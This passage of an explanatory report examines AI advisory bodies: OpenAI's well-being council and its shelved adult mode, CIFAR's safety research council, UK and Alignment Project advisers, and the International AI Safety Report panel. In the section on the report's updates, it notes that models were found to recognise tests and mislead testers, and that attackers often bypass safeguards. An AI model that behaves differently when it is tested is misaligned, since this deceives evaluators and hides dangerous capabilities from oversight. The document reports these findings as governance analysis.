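In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". It said adult mode was still coming. The *Journal* then reported the January objection, which the council had never made public. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to Android Authority, the company confirmed this and said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding about the product.

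In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and OpenAI had not set a launch date for an adult content option, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. The company was still considering the option, so the council's objection had not led to a permanent refusal.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

The council's objection cannot explain the first delay, because OpenAI had missed its December date before the January briefing. The experts, whom OpenAI had chosen, objected unanimously, but OpenAI continued the project at the time.

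OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and making them produce it reliably was harder than the company expected. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also described illegal acts such as incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI also had to block scenes of child abuse and nonconsensual sex while allowing other erotica. Together with the errors in age detection, these difficulties could have delayed the launch even if the whole council had supported it.

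Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Next Web thought this objection might have been decisive, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company had been the deciding factors. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week and was turning towards business software and coding tools. It was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, which it had just listed for investors among the main risks to its business.

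The best evidence that the advice had some effect is the reason OpenAI gave for stopping. It said it wanted to study emotional attachment, the first of the council's two objections. But its own employees had raised related concerns, and the lawsuits had made the issue hard to ignore. OpenAI may also have given this reason because it sounded the most respectable, since a company would rather announce research than admit that its filters do not work or that its investors are unhappy.

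The council's advice was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision. Without it, the technical failures and the investors' doubts would still have given OpenAI good reason to stop. OpenAI's conduct in January suggests that it would have launched adult mode over the council's objection if the technology had worked and investors had liked the product. The members may have strengthened the position of employees who already opposed the plan, but no published account describes how the objection figured in the final discussions.

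The warning may have had more effect after it leaked. It reached the press between the postponement in early March and the decision to shelve the feature, and "sexy suicide coach" was an easy phrase to put in a headline. Investors who worried about OpenAI's reputation now had a specific reason to worry. This is a guess based on the order of events, and the *Financial Times* sources did not say the leak changed anyone's mind.

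### The ethics-washing charge

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing argue that an advisory body can do harm even if its members are honest and competent. The company announces the body when it is under pressure, and the members' reputations reassure customers and lawmakers. The company then takes the advice that suits it. Because the advice is private, the public cannot see what the company rejected and may underestimate how urgently outside rules are needed.

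Much of OpenAI's conduct fits this description. It launched the council during a lawsuit and a federal inquiry, chose the members itself and kept the terms of their work private. The day it launched the council, Altman announced a product that raised the sort of question the council was supposed to consider. OpenAI later published a member's praise for Trusted Contact, but the public learned of the members' objection to adult mode from a newspaper.

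Overruling the council was arguably not improper in itself, because OpenAI never claimed that the council would decide anything. It wrote in September 2025 that it "remains accountable", and repeated the point in October. A company that had to obey its council would also be harder to hold responsible for a bad product, because it could blame the council. But OpenAI could still have explained its decision, and in January it did not tell the public why it thought its experts were wrong.

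The objection is evidence that the members were not there just for show. OpenAI briefed them on an unreleased product, and they opposed it unanimously and bluntly. Members might also speak more freely in private than in a published report. But the charge concerns what the company does with the advice, and independent-minded members can be especially good for a company's reputation if it announces their names and keeps their criticism private. The briefing also came late, about three months after Altman had publicly promised the product.

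Joanna Bryson answered the same charge against Google by arguing that companies worried about liability have a practical reason to build products properly. OpenAI has more reason than most to do so, because a California court has combined a number of cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, and a jury might look badly on a company that its own experts had warned. But fear of lawsuits can also make a company less willing to record warnings, since minutes that help the public judge a decision could also help a plaintiff. It is not known whether this fear influenced OpenAI's decision not to publish minutes.

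Defenders can also point to practical results. If the advisers made an alert to parents kinder, or helped design a tool that brings a friend to someone in danger, users benefit whatever OpenAI's motives were. If OpenAI's account is right, the council's members have changed some decisions, so the strictest form of the charge, that ethics bodies change nothing, is false. A narrower form still holds, because the known successes concern the design of safety features that OpenAI already wanted, and the one known objection to a commercial product did not stop the company from continuing with it.

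Some critics want evidence that does not come from the company. The Jed Foundation asks for mandatory independent audits and published safety figures, such as how often users in danger reached a crisis line. When ChatGPT for Teens appeared in August 2026, Meetali Jain of the campaign group Tech Justice Law argued that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). Neither was writing about the council in particular, but both identify a need it cannot meet, because its members can advise on what a safeguard should look like but cannot test whether it works.

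Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that reviews media for children, did such a test within two months. It found that guardrails OpenAI had promised for the teen version were not working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). OpenAI never said what the council had advised on that product, so the failure does not show that the council's advice was bad.

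One defence of the council is that an advisory body created partly for public relations could still come to constrain the company. Because OpenAI had presented the eight members as leading experts, their opposition to adult mode was news, and ignoring them was more embarrassing than ignoring strangers would have been. But their opposition became public only because somebody told a reporter. OpenAI could make the constraint less dependent on leaks by letting members publish their objections to a product once the company has announced it. Altman had announced adult mode three months before the members objected, so this rule would have let them publish.

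## Advisory bodies that help set research and policy priorities

Some advisory bodies mainly advise a funder, a government team or a non-profit on what to work on, and rarely comment on products. Their influence is hard to trace because a good priority tends to have many supporters, and a committee may only be recommending what its host already planned. The fullest record comes from Canada, where a research funder has published its calls for proposals and the names of its advisers and grant recipients.

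### CIFAR's Research Council

In November 2024 the Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. The government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, to run a grant programme, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*.

CIFAR recruited a Research Council to advise it on delivering the programme. It advertised three of the places, inviting applications from anyone active in Canadian AI with an interest and expertise in safety. The council would meet monthly on Zoom, and members would receive a small annual honorarium.

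CIFAR announced eleven council members in February 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). Two of them, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the law professor Catherine Régis, direct the programme. Eight members, including both directors, were affiliated with Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton or the Vector Institute in Toronto, which are Canada's three national AI institutes. The others came from the University of British Columbia, the government's National Research Council and CIFAR itself. Most members therefore belonged to organisations whose researchers were likely to apply for the funding.

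The council's choice of priorities was limited from the start. In a press release at the launch, CIFAR said its grants would support priorities that the government's institute had identified, while taking international reports into account. The first roadmap was the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists the institute's priorities for 2025-26 as assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the real world, and making them safer. Almost any AI safety project would fit one of these priorities, so the choice of calls and grants mattered more than the list.

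Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that Papernot and Régis narrowed the programme's research scope at a webinar in February 2025. The programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and privacy, and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. It would not fund work on AI's energy use or other environmental effects. Régis said it would choose questions relevant to industry and keep in touch with companies through the three institutes.

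These exclusions are the clearest priorities anyone on the council has stated publicly. But Lowey attributes them to the two directors, and the first call for proposals was open within nine days of the council being announced. Unless the other members had started work earlier, they had little time to influence the call.

### From synthetic content to a courts project

Synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) has the longest documented path from priority to result. Papernot described it at the webinar as an emerging problem because fakes were becoming so realistic and nobody understood what would happen when developers trained new models on the output of old ones.

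In November 2025, CIFAR announced the first two of the research networks it planned to fund on longer-term problems (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). One received C$700,000 over two years to develop a free, open-source tool that courts and people without lawyers could use to spot AI-generated evidence. Maura Grossman, who co-directs it, pointed out that whether somebody goes to jail may depend on whether a video is real. The other network is building tests for bias against Nigerian Pidgin, which AI models often mistake for offensive language.

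By June 2026, five of the six members of the courts network and several colleagues had released the paper *The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence*, according to a listing on the aggregator Pulse Augur. CIFAR also kept synthetic content as a priority, making it one of two streams in its 2026 call for up to three more networks, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*.

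This record links a stated concern to a grant and a publication, but it does not include the council's advice. The government also had its own reasons to fund the work. Canada and Australia jointly lead research on synthetic content for an international network of AI safety institutes, and the Canadian institute published that network's research agenda in July 2025. CIFAR might well have funded the courts project even if the council had never met.

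### The call for social scientists

The council's role in the next round is better documented. In October 2025, CIFAR invited researchers in the social sciences and humanities to lead projects on AI safety, offering up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. Its suggested questions included how chatbots affect people psychologically and how to stop people from using synthetic content to sway political opinions.

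CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) assigned the Research Council and outside experts to evaluate the proposals. Potential benefit to society counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines on the team for 10%.

CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose the eight described in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Several closely match the questions in the call. Michael Inzlicht is studying when a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust it too much in healthcare. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik are testing whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single conversation does. Grant holders must present their findings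 at one of the council's regular meetings, so the results could inform its later advice.

In this round the council helped choose which work received money, which is more influence than most advisory committees can show. It is less clear who decided to hold a call for social scientists or who wrote the questions. CIFAR did not publish the scores with the awards, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it followed the council's ranking or which projects the outside experts preferred.

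The table shows the grants that CIFAR had announced by the end of March 2026. The last column counts projects where CIFAR listed at least one researcher as a member of Mila, Amii or Vector.

| Announced | Projects | Amount for each | With a national institute member |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | 10 |
| November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | 2 |
| February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | 3 |
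| March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | 3 |

### The UK taskforce's advisory board

The British government recruited more prominent advisers for its AI taskforce in 2023 but published much less about what they did. The taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested advanced AI for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State.

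In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven initial members of an expert advisory board. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, brought knowledge of AI research. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Three others were current national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit that November, and the taskforce presented his appointment as a sign of coordination between British AI projects. The board was external to the taskforce, but four of its seven members already worked for or represented the government.

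The taskforce said the board would bridge AI research and national security, but did not list the questions the board would consider. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that board members would "oversee" the development of new approaches, which sounds like a supervisory power that the taskforce had not announced.

The early programme suited these advisers, since it covered cybersecurity, biology and AI systems' ability to act on their own. But the taskforce announced the board and its first research partners in the same report, so it is hard to credit the board with the choice. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In a message from the institute a year after the summit, the institute's chair thanked the board for its support but did not mention any particular advice. The institute continued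 to list an advisory board that included Bengio. A board with three security officials may have good reasons to keep its advice secret, but then outsiders cannot judge whether the advice was useful.

### Advisers to the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the same institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its backers include governments, charities and AI companies, among them CIFAR, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The UK AI Security Institute listed seven expert advisers who would "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund:

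- Yoshua Bengio;
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley;
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, whose place was still to be confirmed;
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University;
- Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neuroscience at New York University;
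- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

These advisers had no stated role in choosing which projects won grants, though they might help a project afterwards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with an assigned "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposal, and funders could also score it by their own criteria. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

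Advisers without a vote can still affect the results. The first criterion was relevance, and the institute particularly welcomed proposals that fitted its priority research areas. Anyone who helped choose those areas would have given some applications an advantage before the panel saw them.

Goldwasser and Lincoln, for example, argued in their published endorsements for "provable guarantees", meaning mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended. Zhijing Jin's project, one of the four Canadian projects in the scheme, uses game theory to look for such guarantees (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). But both advisers praised provable guarantees as something the Alignment Project was already pursuing, so the institute may have chosen them because they agreed with it, and their advice may not have led to the funding.

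### Partnership on AI's two committees

Partnership on AI is a non-profit with about 140 member organisations, including AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It announced its Policy Steering Committee shortly before the 2023 summit. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* describes the committee as an advisory body that will inform the organisation's new work on AI governance. The announcement lists 19 people, from companies such as Microsoft, Apple and IBM as well as human rights groups and the BBC. Partnership on AI chose people with different views to encourage "constructive disagreement".

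In the same announcement, Partnership on AI said it would soon publish draft guidance on the safe release of *foundation models*, large AI models that can serve many purposes. The draft was nearly ready when the policy committee began, so members could at most have influenced later versions.

Partnership on AI later added a European Steering Committee to inform its strategy, programmes and partnerships in the region. Its *European Steering Committee* page lists 18 members, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, as well as critics of the industry such as the Future of Life Institute. The committee meets regularly to discuss topics such as how companies should carry out the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

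Partnership on AI picked some of the committee's topics before forming it. In *Global consensus on AI is fragmented. PAI has a plan*, the organisation said it wanted members to agree on what terms such as "sovereign AI" and "public AI" mean, and to promote transparency. One member, Claudia Roda, took part in a session on AI-generated media that was based on a report Partnership on AI had recently published, according to the American University of Paris' *Partnership on AI European Steering Committee*. The report therefore came before the members' advice, though they may have improved the organisation's later work.

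### Anthropic's national security council

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council a more commercial task. Anthropic (2025) said when it announced the council on 27 August that members would help it find and develop "high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. They would also deepen its partnerships with government and support standards for the responsible use of AI in national security.

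Anthropic's council assumes that governments should use the company's products more and looks for ways to make that happen. A research council, by contrast, might tell its host to study a danger before anyone builds a product. Members of Anthropic's council could still advise against a particular use, and the promise of standards leaves room for that, but Anthropic did not ask them whether it should work with the military at all. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* presented the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a rich market.

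Anthropic chose eleven members from both main American parties, almost all of them former senior officials. They include the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, the former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan and a former deputy director of the CIA. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, also belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Some members have business interests in the field. Shanahan was on the board of the defence contractor Leidos, and Blunt was on the board of a cybersecurity company. Anthropic disclosed these posts but did not say what would happen if a member's advice could benefit another employer.

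Anthropic already had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and special Claude models for national security customers before the council existed, so neither resulted from the council's work. The company promised to add members in the following months, but appears to have published nothing about the council's meetings or advice. It has since had to respond publicly to comments by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and its chief executive has issued a statement on national security uses of AI. The former defence officials on the council were well placed to advise on both, but it is unknown whether Anthropic consulted them.

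### When advisers have a stake in the answer

People who know a field well enough to set its priorities usually work in it, so they or their colleagues may win grants as a result. Even an adviser who will never apply for a grant gains students and attention when a funder favours their subject. Advisers can favour their own subject without being dishonest, since researchers tend to choose subjects they think are important.

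The Canadian programme shows how close the ties between advisers and grant recipients can be. In June 2025 one of its first ten grants went to Sheila McIlraith of the Vector Institute, who had joined the Research Council four months earlier. She planned to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents. Another went to Bengio, who was not on the council but had led the report that CIFAR used as its roadmap. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) does not cover who judged the applications or whether McIlraith recused herself. Both are distinguished researchers who might have won in any competition, so the grants are not evidence of bias, but CIFAR could have explained the procedure in a sentence.

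The institutes' interests are harder to separate from the council's advice. All ten projects in the first round included someone from Mila, Amii or Vector, partly because many of Canada's leading AI researchers belong to one of the three. But for the 2026 networks, CIFAR required every team to include someone from a national institute. There is no evidence that the council asked for this rule.

The call for social scientists is evidence to the contrary. Most of the council's researchers were computer scientists, yet CIFAR required researchers from other disciplines to lead these projects, and none of the members named in February 2025 won a grant. The share of projects with an institute member fell to three in eight. Two council members, Régis in law and Geoffrey Rockwell in the humanities, worked in the fields that benefited, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that a council with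 several disciplines is less likely to give all the money to one.

Funders use several kinds of rule to limit the problem, the simplest of which keeps advisers out of decisions about their own institutions. FFAR, an American foundation for agricultural research, does not let members of its advisory councils evaluate proposals from their employers. Applying such a rule to institute affiliations at CIFAR would have excluded five of the eleven original members from the decision on one first-round project that involved both Mila and Amii. The remaining six could still have judged it, with help from outside experts.

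Canada's main public research funders share a policy that treats a clash between a reviewer's duties and their private, professional, business or public interests as a conflict, even if the clash is only potential or perceived (Canada Research Chairs, *Conflict of Interest*). The Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest and Confidentiality* (2013) names four funders that the policy covers, and CIFAR is not one of them. CIFAR may have similar rules of its own, but it did not include any in the October 2025 call.

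The British taskforce put all its appointments under its department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and government rules on the jobs people may take afterwards. The conflict policy might have applied when the taskforce chose ARC Evals as one of its first partners, because ARC Evals grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded. ARC Evals was a natural choice because it had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the taskforce did not say whether Christiano had any part in choosing it.

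The Alignment Project reduces the risk by having a separate panel choose the grants. This separation matters because Kolter is also on the board of OpenAI, one of the funders, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. But it does not address the risk in advice on research areas. The United Nations requires disclosure from members of its scientific panel on AI, which helps outsiders discount self-interested advice, but a list of employers and shareholdings will not show that an adviser simply prefers proofs to experiments.

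The same few people also advise several of these bodies. Bengio advised the UK taskforce and the Alignment Project while his report guided the Canadian programme, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila is listed on both CIFAR's council and Partnership on AI's policy committee. When these bodies agree on a priority, they may be repeating the view of one small network. Replacing some members at fixed intervals and reserving seats for people from outside AI research would help. CIFAR's programme may soon have more at stake, because the Canadian government pledged C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute in June 2026, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

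## The 30-country panel behind the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which CIFAR used as its first roadmap, has its own advisory committee, and governments choose most of the members. The report reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how to reduce that harm. Its Expert Advisory Panel began in February 2024 with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, later added a nominee. Panel members comment on drafts, but the report's chair decides its final content.

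### From Bletchley Park to the first edition

Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to develop a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the report and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home.

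Governments already had a similar effort, the Global Partnership on AI, in which 28 countries and the EU were researching a range of AI issues. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created new urgency and gave momentum to a separate effort on the most advanced systems, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

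Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore more easily support the same text, but they can also welcome it without acting on it.

### How a draft passes through review

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair has the final decision on its scope, writers and exact wording, and appoints a writing group and senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment, convenes the panel and collects its comments. The panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair.

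The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the order of review in more detail. Combined with the 2024 rules on disagreement, it works like this:

1. The writers, a team of more than 30 people, draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
2. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups all review a combined draft.
3. The writers and the chair consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.
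4. If panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the chair decides.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. Any member who still disagrees may have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

The chair can therefore overrule the entire panel, but must offer members a way to tell readers that they were overruled. At least one member of Bengio's panel has used this right. In the interim report, Ireland's representative "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. OpenAI's well-being council had no such right, and its objection to adult mode became public only through a leak.

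A footnote can show only the disagreements that remain unresolved at the end. The rules do not require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments or the chair to answer them, so outsiders cannot tell how often the panel corrected a mistake or persuaded the writers to add a topic. The UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the interim report, which suggests more power than the rules gave it.

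It is also unclear how much say the panel had in its rules. Pouget and colleagues say that Britain set them unilaterally, while the British government says that the chair and the panel agreed them. Both could be true, since the government published the rules on the day it announced the panel, and members may have accepted a text that officials had already written. The rules covered only the two versions of the first report, and officials were supposed to review the rules before any later report. When the government updated its page on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) in July 2025, it recorded a new list of members but no change to the rules.

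The British government also says there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. This is true only if influence means control, because government nominees and companies commented on the draft and the writers used the comments they found helpful. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included 18 companies (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and about 30 civil society organisations. It makes sense to consult the companies, because they know things about their own systems that nobody else does. But they also have an interest in how the report describes the dangers of their products, and readers cannot see what changes they requested.

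### Why governments do not approve the text

The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* said that the principles drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the IPCC gives governments a much larger role. Representatives of 195 member states must approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and a full assessment usually takes five to seven years.

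Governments find it harder to disown a report when they have negotiated every sentence, and Pouget and colleagues credit this process with bringing the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policy. They also mention accusations that the IPCC made its predictions too optimistic in order to reach political compromise. Bengio's report avoids this danger and can appear every year, but a government can take part in the review without committing to the findings. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

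### Who the governments chose

In July 2025, the UK government listed 28 national nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* panel. At least half worked for a ministry or another part of government. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and Singapore nominated a senior official from its media and communications regulator. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer.

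Officials like these can take a finding directly to the people who write policy, and the panel's stated duties include promoting the report in members' own countries. Academics may find it harder to reach a minister, but they are often better able to judge the research. A mix of officials and academics makes less sense for a panel that, according to the report, gives "technical feedback only". The American nominee in July 2025 was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, whose job title suggests legal expertise.

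Under the rules, members are "nominated representatives", so it is unclear whom they speak for. The World Health Organization, by contrast, tells its experts to serve in a personal capacity. A civil servant on Bengio's panel may feel obliged to defend a ministry's position, and readers of the Irish footnote could not be sure whether it gave one expert's opinion or a government's.

Nomination also makes membership unstable. Governments review their choices after each summit, and some are slow to choose. In July 2025, seven months before the second edition, Australia and the Philippines had no nominee. Bronwyn Fox had represented Australia for the first edition, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), and Liming Zhu of the national science agency later took the role for the second. Britain also changed its nominee, from Angela McLean to Chris Johnson.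 But Kitano, the UN's Amandeep Gill and Spain's Nuria Oliver were on the panel in both February 2024 and July 2025.

### The United States leaves

By February 2026 the Philippines had also filled its vacancy, but the United States was no longer on the list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the final members as nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report's figure of "over 30 countries and international organisations" includes the three organisations, so it is easy to mistake for more than 30 countries.

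Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to endorse the final one. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The United States may have objected to the text, or it may have declined as part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements.

The American decision did not stop the report, because the chair needed nobody's approval to publish it. If the panel had worked like the IPCC, the United States could have held up the summary or demanded changes in return for its support. However, the panel lost its official link to the government of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

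Most countries have never had a nominee on the panel. It grew out of the list of countries invited to the Bletchley Park summit, and Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the countries involved were largely high-income. Only three of the 29 countries on the panel in 2026 were in sub-Saharan Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Civil society groups from countries without a seat can still review a draft of the report.

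### Five publications in less than two years

The subject changed so quickly that Bengio's team started to publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, between the full editions.

| Published | Main coverage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Capabilities, risks, and ways to test and reduce them | First version |
| First full edition, January 2025 | The same subjects, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Companies and civil society groups reviewed the draft |
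| First Key Update, October 2025 | New capabilities and their effect on biological, cyber and oversight risks | First report between editions |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Technical safeguards and how companies manage risk | Left society's ability to withstand harm for the next edition |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems | Added forecasts and scenarios, and dropped several broader subjects |

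The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), said that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. The main change was the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that these models were a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but that millions of people used them every day by October. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

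The updates let the team revise its account of a new danger as evidence came in. The October 2025 update reported that a few studies, mostly in laboratories, had found models that recognised when they were being tested and misled the testers, but it stressed that the practical implications were uncertain. Four months later, the second edition reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities. A government that relied only on the yearly editions would have learned of the problem's growing importance several months later.

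The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered what developers were doing about such risks. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, but that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Governments need both facts, because a company can have a framework and still have weak defences.

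Faster publication leaves a part-time panel less time to comment. The two updates came out within about a month of each other, and both credit the panel with technical feedback. Under the 2024 rules, the panel was to meet at least twice for each report, but those rules weren't written with updates in mind, and neither update's description of the panel explains how it reviewed the text. Even the updates lag behind the technology, as the October one gave test results from August.

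### Arguments about scope

Pouget and colleagues thought the interim report was too narrow. It covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and face recognition, which already affected large numbers of people. It discussed risks, although many countries cared at least as much about benefits. It relied on published sources, with no way to include secret government research or companies' private data, and the public was not invited to comment.

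The second edition narrowed the scope further, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It kept chapters on how AI affects employment and people's autonomy. Bengio wrote in his foreword that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, could cover the broader subjects. He said the change followed "extensive consultation" but did not say whether the panel had asked for it.

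This is close to what Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They described the narrow scope as a limitation but did not want one report to cover everything, because a broad report takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. They proposed a yearly assessment of advanced AI led by independent scientists, and a slower, broader UN report that governments would help write. The division works only if the other report covers what Bengio's leaves out and policymakers read both. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition could think bias matters less than it did a year earlier, when the writers had left it to someone else.

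Critics also objected to how the report treated the risks it did cover. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition from the field of system safety, argued that the report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. A reliable AI system can still cause harm if a hospital or a bank uses it badly, and tests of the model alone will not reveal this. The paper credited the report with acknowledging that technical tests often miss hazards because real-world conditions are different. The second edition partly addressed the criticism with sections on institutional problems, companies' risk management and how society can prepare for harm.

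Irish worries about tone had less effect on the report's purpose. The second edition acknowledges that AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, but it is still about risk. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, added fair access to computing power and data, a concern that matters to many poorer countries.

The second edition has no separate section on how AI could help companies create monopolies or on how it could help politicians tighten their hold on power. This omission is harder to explain, because Bengio, who as chair has the final say on the report's scope, told Transformer when the edition came out that people paid too little attention to these dangers.

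### Who has used the report

The first full edition of the report had its best chance to influence governments at the Paris summit of February 2025, and critics thought the summit wasted it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that delegates should at least have addressed the report's security concerns, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Britain, which had commissioned the report, objected that the summit's declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Knott (2025), a computer scientist in New Zealand, wrote in the seminar slides *2025 AI Safety Report* that the report was supposed to inform the discussion in Paris, but "that didn't happen!"

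Some governments have at least passed the report on. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on the day it appeared. The Australian government has pages summarising both editions and naming the Australian contributors. In Spain, Oliver's research institute presented her as the country's representative on a report that it expected to shape the future of AI safety (de Miguel, 2024). These examples suggest that the panel helps the report circulate, which was one of its tasks, but none of them is a policy that a government adopted because of the report.

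CIFAR's decision to use the report as a roadmap is better evidence, because the Canadian programme later awarded grants under priorities that took the report into account. But even this example involves an institution close to Bengio, since Mila is central to the Canadian programme and provides five of the 14 people in the report's secretariat. The British AI Security Institute provides the other nine.

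The evidence that the report influenced companies is weaker. The second edition records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies attributed those safeguards to their own tests. Several of them reviewed the report's draft, but no published evidence links a change in their products to the report.

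## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations chose the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants. One of the co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which is older than the panel. The members serve as individuals and write their own report, which no government has to approve. They published a preliminary report in July 2026. Much of the criticism since then has been about the panel's funding and its members' outside interests.

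### From temporary advisers to a standing panel
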